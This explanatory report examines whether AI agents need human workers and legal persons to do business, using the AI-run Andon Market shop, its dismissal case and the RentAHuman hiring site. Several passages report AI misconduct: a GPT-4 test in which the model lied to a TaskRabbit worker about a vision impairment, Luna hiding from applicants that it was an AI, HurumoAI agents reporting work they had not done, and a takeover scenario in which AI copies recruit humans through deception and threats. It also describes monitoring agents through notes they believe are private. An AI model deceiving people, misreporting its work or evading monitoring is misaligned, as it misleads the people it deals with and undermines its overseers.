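# Whether AI systems need human workers and legal standing to do business, and how labour markets respond to AI agents

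## What an AI system needs from people to do business

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, spending money or hiring. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the software plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats the process.

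Companies use these agents for shopping, among other jobs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes, for example, how OpenAI built a checkout into its chatbot and how Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature passes a customer's address and payment details to other merchants. Here the agent spends a customer's money on the customer's instructions. Running a business also requires someone to do the physical work, own the stock, hold the money and answer for the debts. An AI agent can do little of the physical work today and has no legal capacity to do the rest, so it needs people for both.

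One argument holds that this reliance gives people a lasting hold over AI systems. It runs in four steps:

1. Some tasks need a body or a human presence, such as lifting a box or letting in an inspector.
2. Owning property, making contracts, holding a bank account and employing staff all need a legal person, and no AI system is one.
3. So whatever an AI agent does in the economy passes through people, who can refuse, ask for payment or end up in court.
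4. So AI systems, and the companies that run them, have to keep people willing, and people keep a say in what AI systems do.

The claim about bodies is about current machines, and better robots would narrow it. The claim about legal persons rests on law, which legislatures can change. Step 3 also does not strictly follow from step 2, because a legal person need not be a human being. Companies are legal persons too, and although humans normally own or control them, the zero-member LLC is an attempt to create one with no human owner. The move from step 3 to step 4 looks weakest, since people who can refuse do not necessarily have a say.

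### Persons, companies and agents

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court on either side of a case. Adults qualify, and so do companies, universities and cities. Legal standing, in the broad sense, means having those capacities. (Lawyers also use the phrase for the narrower right to bring a particular lawsuit.)

People form companies partly for limited liability, the rule that owners lose no more than they put in. If Ana puts $5,000 into a company and the company ends up owing $40,000, the creditors can take whatever the company has, and Ana loses her $5,000. They normally cannot take her house unless she committed fraud or gave a personal guarantee. If she had traded in her own name, she would owe the full $40,000.

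The formal employer is the legal person that signs the employment contract and owes the wages and protections, whoever gives the daily orders. In temporary agency work, for example, the agency signs the contract and runs the payroll, while a supervisor at another firm tells the worker what to do. The same split can also exist in a store like Andon Market, where an AI manages human employees.

The word "agent" is confusing because it had a legal meaning long before people applied it to software. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that they want another person, the agent, to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. For example, when an office manager orders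 paper for their company, the manager is the agent and the company is the principal, so the company owes the paper merchant the money.

Agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, so an AI agent is not legally an agent. Law professor Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compared a computer program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, which are instruments of whoever uses them. An AI agent cannot be a principal either, because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. In everyday use, though, the word "principal" fits the person or company an AI agent acts for.

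Treating software as a tool is in one respect harder on the user than treating it as an agent, because the user cannot escape a deal by showing that the software had no authority to make it. A company can use that defence when a human being makes the deal. DeMott recounts a case in which a man writing from a company e-mail address bought disused railcars for scrap and paid $115,757.36 in invoices with a check that bounced. The seller sued the company whose domain name appeared in the address and lost, because the address alone gave the seller no good reason to believe that the man could commit the company to a purchase. According to DeMott, if a program misfires in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty machine.

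### How software already makes contracts

US legislators wrote this view into statute around the year 2000, when the software was mostly ordering systems and web shops. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that each state can adopt. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary, reports that 49 states and the District of Columbia have done so, while New York has its own statute. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual's review. The most relevant rule here, found in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, is that electronic agents can form a contract between the parties "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

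The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), similarly prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, but it explicitly requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An AI agent that shops for a customer easily meets this condition, but one that acts for nobody cannot, because there is no person to whom a court could attribute its action. A seller dealing with such an agent could not rely on this protection and would have nobody to collect from.

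Users may bear the loss when an AI tool makes a mistake. Proskauer's lawyers give the example of someone who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose AI tool buys a £250 pair from Britain. They think the seller probably has a contract with the user. The user can try to recover the money from the tool's developer, but the developer's terms of service quite likely disclaim the loss. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under UETA an individual can undo a purchase if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and a company cannot remove that right through its terms. This is a good reason for the "confirm your order" prompts that many shopping agents still show.

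In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping assistant into Amazon's site. Amazon had obtained the order in March under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an old anti-hacking statute, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. The judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They limited the holding to that kind of claim and that record, and left open whether Perplexity might be responsible for the assistant's conduct in other suits, such as one over harm it caused. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's account, expects later courts to look closely at how much a provider does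 for its users. A provider that does enough could become the one who acted, though nobody has yet established how much is enough.

European lawyers reach much the same conclusion by different reasoning. An AI agent has no legal personality there either, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, and it binds the user only under a mandate, meaning an authority that the user has granted. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from US Senator Warner's office, summarises a draft bill that would create a framework for individuals to designate agents to act for them online. In all of these, the software's authority comes from a person.

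### A small online shop

Suppose Ana's company sells enamel mugs online, and an AI agent runs the shop. The agent picks the designs, writes the product pages and answers customers. It still needs the following from others.

| Step | What the agent can do | Who supplies the legal capacity | Who supplies the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Find a free name, fill in the form, pay | The company, which accepts the registrar's terms | Hardly anyone |
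| Bank account | Prepare the application | The company as account holder, with Ana's identity papers | Ana, for the identity check |
| Tax number | Fill in the form, keep the books | The company as taxpayer | Ana, for a signature |
| Supplier contract | Compare quotes, bargain, place orders | The company as buyer | Factory workers |
| Packing | Print labels, book the courier | The company as the warehouse's customer; the warehouse firm as formal employer | Packers and drivers |
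| Returns | Answer the complaint, send the refund | The company, as the seller whom a customer can sue | Someone who opens the parcel and looks at the mug |

Every row of the table requires a legal person. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that banks ask for passports or social security numbers, and that card networks require a registered business with a tax identification number. An AI system has none of these. Xu argues more broadly that every action by today's agents ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

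The table lists fewer needs for physical work than for legal capacity, and the amount of physical work depends on what the shop sells. If Ana's agent sold e-books, it would not need packers, drivers or a factory, but it would still need all the legal capacity in the table except for the warehouse contract. Mugs need packing for every order, whereas Ana's part might take a day or two at the start, after which the agent could trade in her company's name for months without asking her anything. Legal capacity therefore takes little human work to obtain, but it leaves Ana with the power to close the account, which no packer has.

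Xu proposes a way for AI systems to do business without a bank. Any person or program can generate a pair of cryptographic keys and use them to hold and send digital currency without identity papers. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can then hold the buyer's payment and release it once the seller meets a condition. The scheme makes sense for Xu's example of one agent hiring another to run a computation, because software can check a proof that the computation is correct. It is harder to use for an order of mugs, because a person or device has to check whether they arrived cracked and report the result. A supplier who wants to be able to sue also gains little from a key pair with no legal person behind it.

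### Needing someone and needing you

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of why it would matter for people to remain necessary. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which gives firms and rulers a reason to look after people even where nobody has a vote. In the US, labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Most consumers have money to spend only because someone needs their work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders.

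Kulveit and colleagues expect the need for people to fade as AI systems become the cheaper and better option, without a sudden takeover or a plot. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose ground to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. One critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. That assumption affects how fast the change would happen more than how it would happen.

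The evidence for the mechanism is historical, and the most telling part concerns rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive. They still need soldiers, administrators and a loyal elite, whom they can pay, but they can do without everyone else's cooperation. If that reading is right, people are protected by being needed in large numbers, and an AI-run business that needs one owner and a few packers falls far short of that.

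Holden Karnofsky had made the opposing case three years earlier in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems can do whatever a remote worker can and that they work together against humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would have no bodies or property, but he does not think this would stop them. They could win human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, give them inventions or money-making advice, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. Humans would own everything on paper, so the authorities would have little to notice.

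His methods don't include ordinary wages, but wages illustrate the point more simply. Someone who would refuse to help a hostile machine may well pack boxes for a shop at the going rate without asking who, or what, runs it. The argument also holds if the AI isn't hostile, since it requires only an AI agent with money and people who want to earn some.

An AI agent that needs help from some person is much less constrained than one that needs the consent of a particular person. Suppose that 95% of people would turn down a certain job for an AI agent, and that each decides independently. If the agent can ask only one person, it will probably fail. If it can ask 100, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so each person's separate right to refuse does little to stop the agent.

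Refusals have more effect when people refuse together, as they do in a strike, under a professional code or under a law that punishes anyone who helps, and when few people are in a position to say yes. The threat of a lawsuit applies to whoever agrees to take part, but it deters only those with something to lose, and limited liability caps what Ana has at stake. Parties that the agent cannot easily replace have more power over it. Ana can close her company's account, and Amazon can in effect do the same. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms it sets for its own users. A shop that depends on sales through Amazon needs Amazon's agreement, however many packers are willing to work for it.

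## Andon Market: an AI manager with human employees

Andon Market is a small gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco. An AI agent, Luna, has managed the shop and its human staff since it opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, built Luna on Anthropic's Claude models to test whether an AI can hire and manage people, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, a phone, email and access to the security cameras, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

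Luna is in much the same position as the agent that sells Ana's mugs, except that it also gives orders to the people who do the physical work. Besides labour and legal capacity, it has needed someone to tell it when it was overlooking a problem, a need the mug example left out.

Nearly all public information about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which chose which logs to release and benefits from the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, a report for the local news site SFist, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But the lab also builds its reputation on finding what AI agents get wrong, and it has published plenty of unflattering material about Luna.

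### Opening the shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and left most other decisions to Luna, an AI agent. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The store sells books, candles, prints and games.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after one call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

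Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the job listing would confuse candidates and deter good ones. When one applicant remarked that they couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. If Luna was right about the listing, some people would rather not work for an AI, and its silence took away their chance to refuse, since people can only refuse to help an AI system if they know they are dealing with one.

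Time's report gives March as the opening date, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) and News Anyway give 1 April. Both may be right, because the March date is attached to the $100,000 starting balance, and Luna needed time to buy stock and hire people before the shop opened.

### What Luna decided and what people supplied

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna called itself the "de facto CEO" and claimed to "own and operate" the shop. It runs most of the operation, but the shop belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a company that Andon Labs owns outright.

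| Matter | What Luna did | What people and companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the concept, the look and the hours | Andon Labs signed the lease and owes the rent |
| Stock | Chose products, suppliers and prices | Attendants restock the shelves |
| Services | Registered for waste collection, arranged an alarm system | A company is the customer; an Andon Labs employee acted as Luna's contact |
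| Staff | Wrote the advertisements, interviewed, chose, drew up the rota | Andon Labs signs the employment contracts and guarantees the pay |
| Sales | Answers the shop phone, sends payment links | Attendants greet customers |

Permits belong in the right-hand column too. California requires a seller's permit for a shop like this, and Luna cannot hold one.

The lease shows how much legal standing matters. The rent totals $270,000 over three years, and Luna's whole budget would cover about 13 months of it. The landlord can seek the rest from Andon Labs.

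The staff's formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their wages however badly the shop does. The lab promised in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). The arrangement is good for the workers, but because of it we can't learn from the experiment whether people would take a job from an AI with no company behind it.

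Luna also has supervisors at Andon Labs. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice, the agent describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", its name for the lab's staff. A separate program checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts staff when it breaks a rule, and they can then step in through Slack. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), they have had to do so several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves paid attention to it.

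### Running the shop

Luna made many of its mistakes because it lost track of things or reasoned poorly about the physical world. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It picked someone based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

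John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, tried to buy two mugs in June. Customers normally order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card or a payment app, because nobody had authorised them to. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other. Luna sometimes did not reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

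In this case the employee depended on the software and could not make a sale, even with the goods and the customers in front of them. A reasonable owner would fix this by letting employees take payments, but that would also make the shop less of an experiment in AI management.

### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company said that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. Time, which had access to the shop's management logs, published its own account the same day, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

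Luna originally had no rules for staff. It wrote a full handbook after someone at Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the attendance policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. Repeated lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

One employee then began arriving late almost every day and was eventually late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident. Once, when the employee wrote that they would be there at 10:45, Luna told them not to rush, saying the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

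Luna had lost track of its own policy by then. A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and the handbook was no longer part of that text. Luna could have searched its stored notes for the handbook but did not until someone told it to.

At that rate, a worker is late for the third time after about four shifts, which would have been grounds for a warning if Luna had not been excusing every instance. The policy counted only unexcused lateness, so on a strict reading the employee may never have broken the rule.

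Eventually the lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it, looked at the record again and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not think dismissal was justified, because there was "no prior formal step on file", but it offered to go further if the staff thought it was giving too little weight to some reason for doing so.

A staff member told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about the employee's lateness, and that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the employee's shifts. The message continued, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna concluded that the earlier warnings had not worked and recommended parting ways. Petersson admitted to Time that the message was a leading question that signalled the answer he wanted, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*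 (2026).

Luna advised that a person should deliver the news in conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Before leaving the job, the employee messaged Luna mid-shift to say they were heading out, and the door camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna ordered them to come straight back. It then noted for the Board that this supported a separation "already greenlit", which suggests the Board had approved the dismissal by then.

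The published accounts conflict on some details:

- **The model.** The Next Web gives Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs' own announcement gives Claude Opus 4.8, and the lab is the better authority on its own software. Sonnet 4.6 may be the model that Luna started with.
- **The date.** The Indian Express puts the dismissal in the month before Time's article, so in July. That fits with News Anyway's account of another incident in July, after the dismissal, when Luna was already running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.
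- **The warnings.** The Next Web also reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged training for months. The log that Mint quotes contradicts this, since Luna itself found no formal step on record. Someone at Andon Labs probably held the offline conversations.
- **The count.** The 27 late arrivals without a warning that etailment mentions probably cover more than this one employee.

### How far the AI fired anyone

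Luna wrote the rules, reviewed the record and recommended the dismissal, but it had not noticed the problem and at first judged that the employee should stay. The contract was with Andon Labs, so Luna could not end it. If the lab's staff had said nothing, Luna would very likely have gone on telling the employee not to worry. According to Petersson, a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner.

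It is harder to say why Luna changed its mind. The staff member's message mentioned the earlier conversations, which answered Luna's objection that nobody had taken a formal step, but it also hinted at the desired answer. Andon Labs could test whether the fact alone was enough by giving it to the model without the hint. It replayed the scenario on seven leading models and claims that most would have done what Luna did. That is good evidence that the result was not a quirk of Opus 4.8. But if the replays included the leading question, they mainly show that the models respond to hints.

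An employer could use an AI manager to hide its own role in a decision about a worker. The staff at Andon Labs had already formed a view of the employee when they gave it to Luna, which returned it as a recommendation. They published the exchange, but another company might tell the worker only that the system had reviewed their attendance.

The claim to be first also needs qualifying. *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, an account of the Time article in the Russian magazine Профиль, points out that companies had already used software to dismiss people, especially temporary workers under algorithmic control. The new element is a general-purpose language model acting as manager and discussing the case in ordinary sentences.

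If anything, Luna is too lenient. In the July incident, an employee said they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". Petersson does not expect this leniency to last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and the more ruthless models made more money in his tests.

### The accounts and the workers

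After five months, Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. Sales over that time came to about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its models, according to etailment.

These figures cannot include all the costs. If the takings went into Luna's account, it spent about $59,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) would use $57,500 of that, leaving about $1,300 for stock, a mural and everyone's wages. Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills from other funds, so the real loss is bigger than the $39,000 drop in the balance.

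The shop would need to sell roughly $31,600 worth of goods a month to break even, and it sells about $4,000. This assumes that it keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, and that one attendant works 50 hours a week at $20 an hour, or about $4,300 a month. Rent adds $7,500 and the AI about $4,000, which brings monthly costs to about $15,800.

Some of this is Luna's fault. It charges $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25, and an employee said that many of the other products come mostly from Amazon, where customers can shop for themselves. Luna also costs $4,000 a month, which would pay a full-time worker about $23 an hour, although that worker would not be on duty day and night.

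An employee who has worked at the store part-time since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal did not trouble him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make money.

Felix Carson, another employee, told Time that he found working for an AI deeply unpleasant, that he was there because he needed the job, and that he hoped AI managers would not become common. He still turned up for work, which suggests that ordinary wages are enough for an AI agent to hire people who dislike the idea of working for one. The dismissed employee did not respond to Time's request for comment.

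In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering the software behind its experiments to other companies as a platform called Pion. A customer sets the general direction, and a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents that have email, a phone, a browser and access to bank accounts. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, Andon Market was running on Pion by mid-September and the businesses on the platform were still losing money. If Luna's balance kept falling at the pace of the first five months, it would be about $30,000 by mid-December and would run out around April 2027, with almost two years left on the lease.

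### Other businesses under AI management

Before Andon Market, Andon Labs worked on vending machines. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, gave products away, and was talked into selling tungsten cubes at a loss by staff. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer and tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

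Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave Claudius a newer model and better tools for tracking customers, stock and payments, and added locations in New York and London. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, although Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. A vending machine needs no attendants and very little space. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the platform, attributes the early losses of the San Francisco shop and its Stockholm counterpart to rent and staff wages. An owner who wanted such a shop to make money would therefore look for ways to run it without staff.

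Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring the lab's vending agents by letting a model keep private notes, telling it that nobody else can see them, and then reading them. This works only while the model believes the notes are private.

According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Andon Labs signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held telephone interviews and made offers. The baristas supplied common sense about kitchens as well as labour. When Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to avoid spoilage, although the sandwiches needed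 fresh ones. Willison (2026), who collected these stories on his blog, adds that the baristas put Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a company staffed almost entirely by AI agents, from the chief executive down. He described the experiment in his podcast *Shell Game* and in *Wired*. The agents reported progress on work they had not done. When he joked about a company retreat, they messaged each other about it until they had used up the credits that paid for them. They did help produce a working website, which offers to waste time on the internet on the user's behalf. HurumoAI sold only software, so it did not need anyone to unpack boxes, but Ratliff still had to start the agents working and sometimes stop them.

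### The law on dismissal by software

Luna's part in the dismissal probably did not affect whether it was lawful. Most employees in California work "at will", so the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal, such as race or age. The employer is legally responsible for the decision whether it used a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI agent to make it.

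People can therefore bring discrimination claims over decisions that software makes. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, discusses the case of a man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. A court let his claim proceed as a nationwide collective action on a theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect, so the claimant does not have to show what went on inside the software.

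Luna may have created a similar risk for its owner. SUCCESS magazine reported that Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. If so, any claim under California's equal pay law would be against Andon Labs as the formal employer.

California's legislators have tried to regulate how employers use AI to discipline and dismiss workers. They were still debating bills in July 2025, when Gilman (2025) wrote in Fortune about managers who ask AI whom to fire. That September they passed SB 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output alongside other evidence, such as personnel files. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice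 requirements would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for larger businesses that let software replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as dismissals. From January 2027 these businesses must tell the people affected in advance and let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The duties do not apply if the decision involves a person who understands the software's output, looks at other information and has the authority to decide differently, which requires more than clicking "approve" on a list of names. Andon Labs' review of Luna's recommendation would probably qualify. The rules would not normally apply to a shop as small as Andon Market.

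The EU has gone further, but only for digital labour platforms. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account. The worker can demand an explanation and a review. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, since reviewers who fear for their jobs are a weak check on the software.

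Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government misses the deadline, workers generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and have to wait for the national law.

The directive would probably not help Mona's baristas. It covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which organise people's work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. A café with an AI manager and ordinary employment contracts does not fit that definition well.

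The baristas would have to turn to the EU's general data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, the rule may still apply when an employer simply adopts an AI manager's recommendation to dismiss someone, even if a person signs the letter.

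Rules like these require a human decision however good AI becomes, but they would create few jobs. One trained reviewer could handle a large company's dismissals, which may be enough to protect workers from careless decisions.

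## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents hire people

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers, acquire money and resist a shutdown. One test involved TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes it in a few lines. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

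The episode drew more attention than ARC's evaluators had expected, and they later published a fuller log, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that people did much more than the short version suggests. The evaluators came up with the plan to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave the model a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown), an e-mail address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for typing and clicking and described each page to it in text. When the 2Captcha login page showed a CAPTCHA, the model proposed giving it to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that proposal and wrote in a hint that the worker could solve the CAPTCHA.

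The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked the worker from a list and sent the screenshots. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then made up the vision impairment without prompting. Afterwards it left a five-star review and added a 10% tip to a bill of $28.64. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test to avoid bothering the worker again. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

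Agents can now operate a browser themselves, so they would not need the researcher to do it for them, and they probably would not need the hint. They would still need somebody's account and debit card.

### How the site works

RentAHuman opened at the start of February 2026 to connect AI agents with people for hire. According to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026), founders Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built it in a day and a half by letting AI write the code. The company had a team of three when it joined a start-up programme that spring, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*.

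A hire goes through these steps:

1. A person creates a profile with a location, skills and an hourly rate.
2. A developer connects an agent to the site, either through its API (an interface that lets one program use another) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools.
3. The agent searches the profiles by place, skill and price. It can message one person directly or post a bounty, a task with a fixed reward, and let people apply.
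4. The agent chooses someone, and the site holds the client's money in escrow while the work is under way.
5. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo with the time or location attached.
6. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

The site takes a cut. People can also skip the agent and post tasks by hand.

At first workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet and were paid in Ethereum or in stablecoins, digital currencies that track the dollar. By mid-2026 clients could also fund the escrow by card, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*. Card payments make clients easier to trace but are subject to the banking system's restrictions. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes learning during registration that bounties were not available in Iran.

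The home page now advertises ordinary commercial services such as putting signs on busy corners, comparing designs and testing apps. The company has also worked on an AI-managed laundromat, and it records household chores for firms that train robots. The recordings are an odd product for a business that depends on work machines can't do, because they help robots learn to do that work.

### How many tasks there are and who posts them

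In mid-February, Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including ones for counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. The site claimed around half a million registered people at the time, so there seemed to be about 45 people for every ad.

The real ratio of registered people to postings was much worse. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all the public postings on 20 February and got 303, while the home page showed 12,049. Each posting states how many people the client will take, and these numbers add up to exactly 12,049, so the home page was almost certainly counting places. A posting that wants 500 people to follow a social media account would count 500 times. With 539,000 people registered, there were nearly 1,800 for each posting.

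The number of registrations also overstates how many people were available for work. On 6 February, the site claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, but only a small number of the workers had connected the wallet they needed to be paid, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* puts the share at 13%.

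Sign-ups levelled off in later counts. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed more than 787,000 profiles in early December but no total for tasks.

| Date in 2026 | People registered | Work on offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 81,000 | About 80 active agents | The News International |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 postings with 12,049 places | Mehta and Deshkumar |
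| 11 March | 590,000 | 11,300 "active bounties", probably places | Becher |
| July | 776,000 | Not given | JURIST |
| Early December | 787,000 | Not given | RentAHuman |

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) has the largest dataset on the tasks, with 980 postings collected from RentAHuman and one from a rival site on 31 May. Two people coded every posting separately, and a third settled disagreements. Removing advertisements and offers of services left 779 real tasks, of which clients had already cancelled 404. The collection isn't a random sample, and some of the site's searches failed, so it may miss some tasks.

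It is much less clear how many of the clients were AI agents. In February, 99 of the 303 postings (32.7%) had come through the API or MCP, from 28 accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar could tell because the site's server gives each posting an identifier that depends on how the client logged in. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is hard to do by hand. But a person could do it with a simple script, so the share of postings by AI agents acting on their own may well be lower than a third. On the other hand, an agent using an ordinary browser looks like a human client in these data.

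In the May data, 72 of the 779 tasks, about 9%, had a label naming an agent or bot as the client. The label is unreliable, since in February it read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including every one that came in through software. The low share in May therefore doesn't show that agents had lost interest since February. The May tasks with an agent label more often required someone to act in the physical world (75%, against 45% for clients labelled human). This would fit with agents hiring people for what they can't do themselves, but the 72 tasks came from only 20 client names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test.

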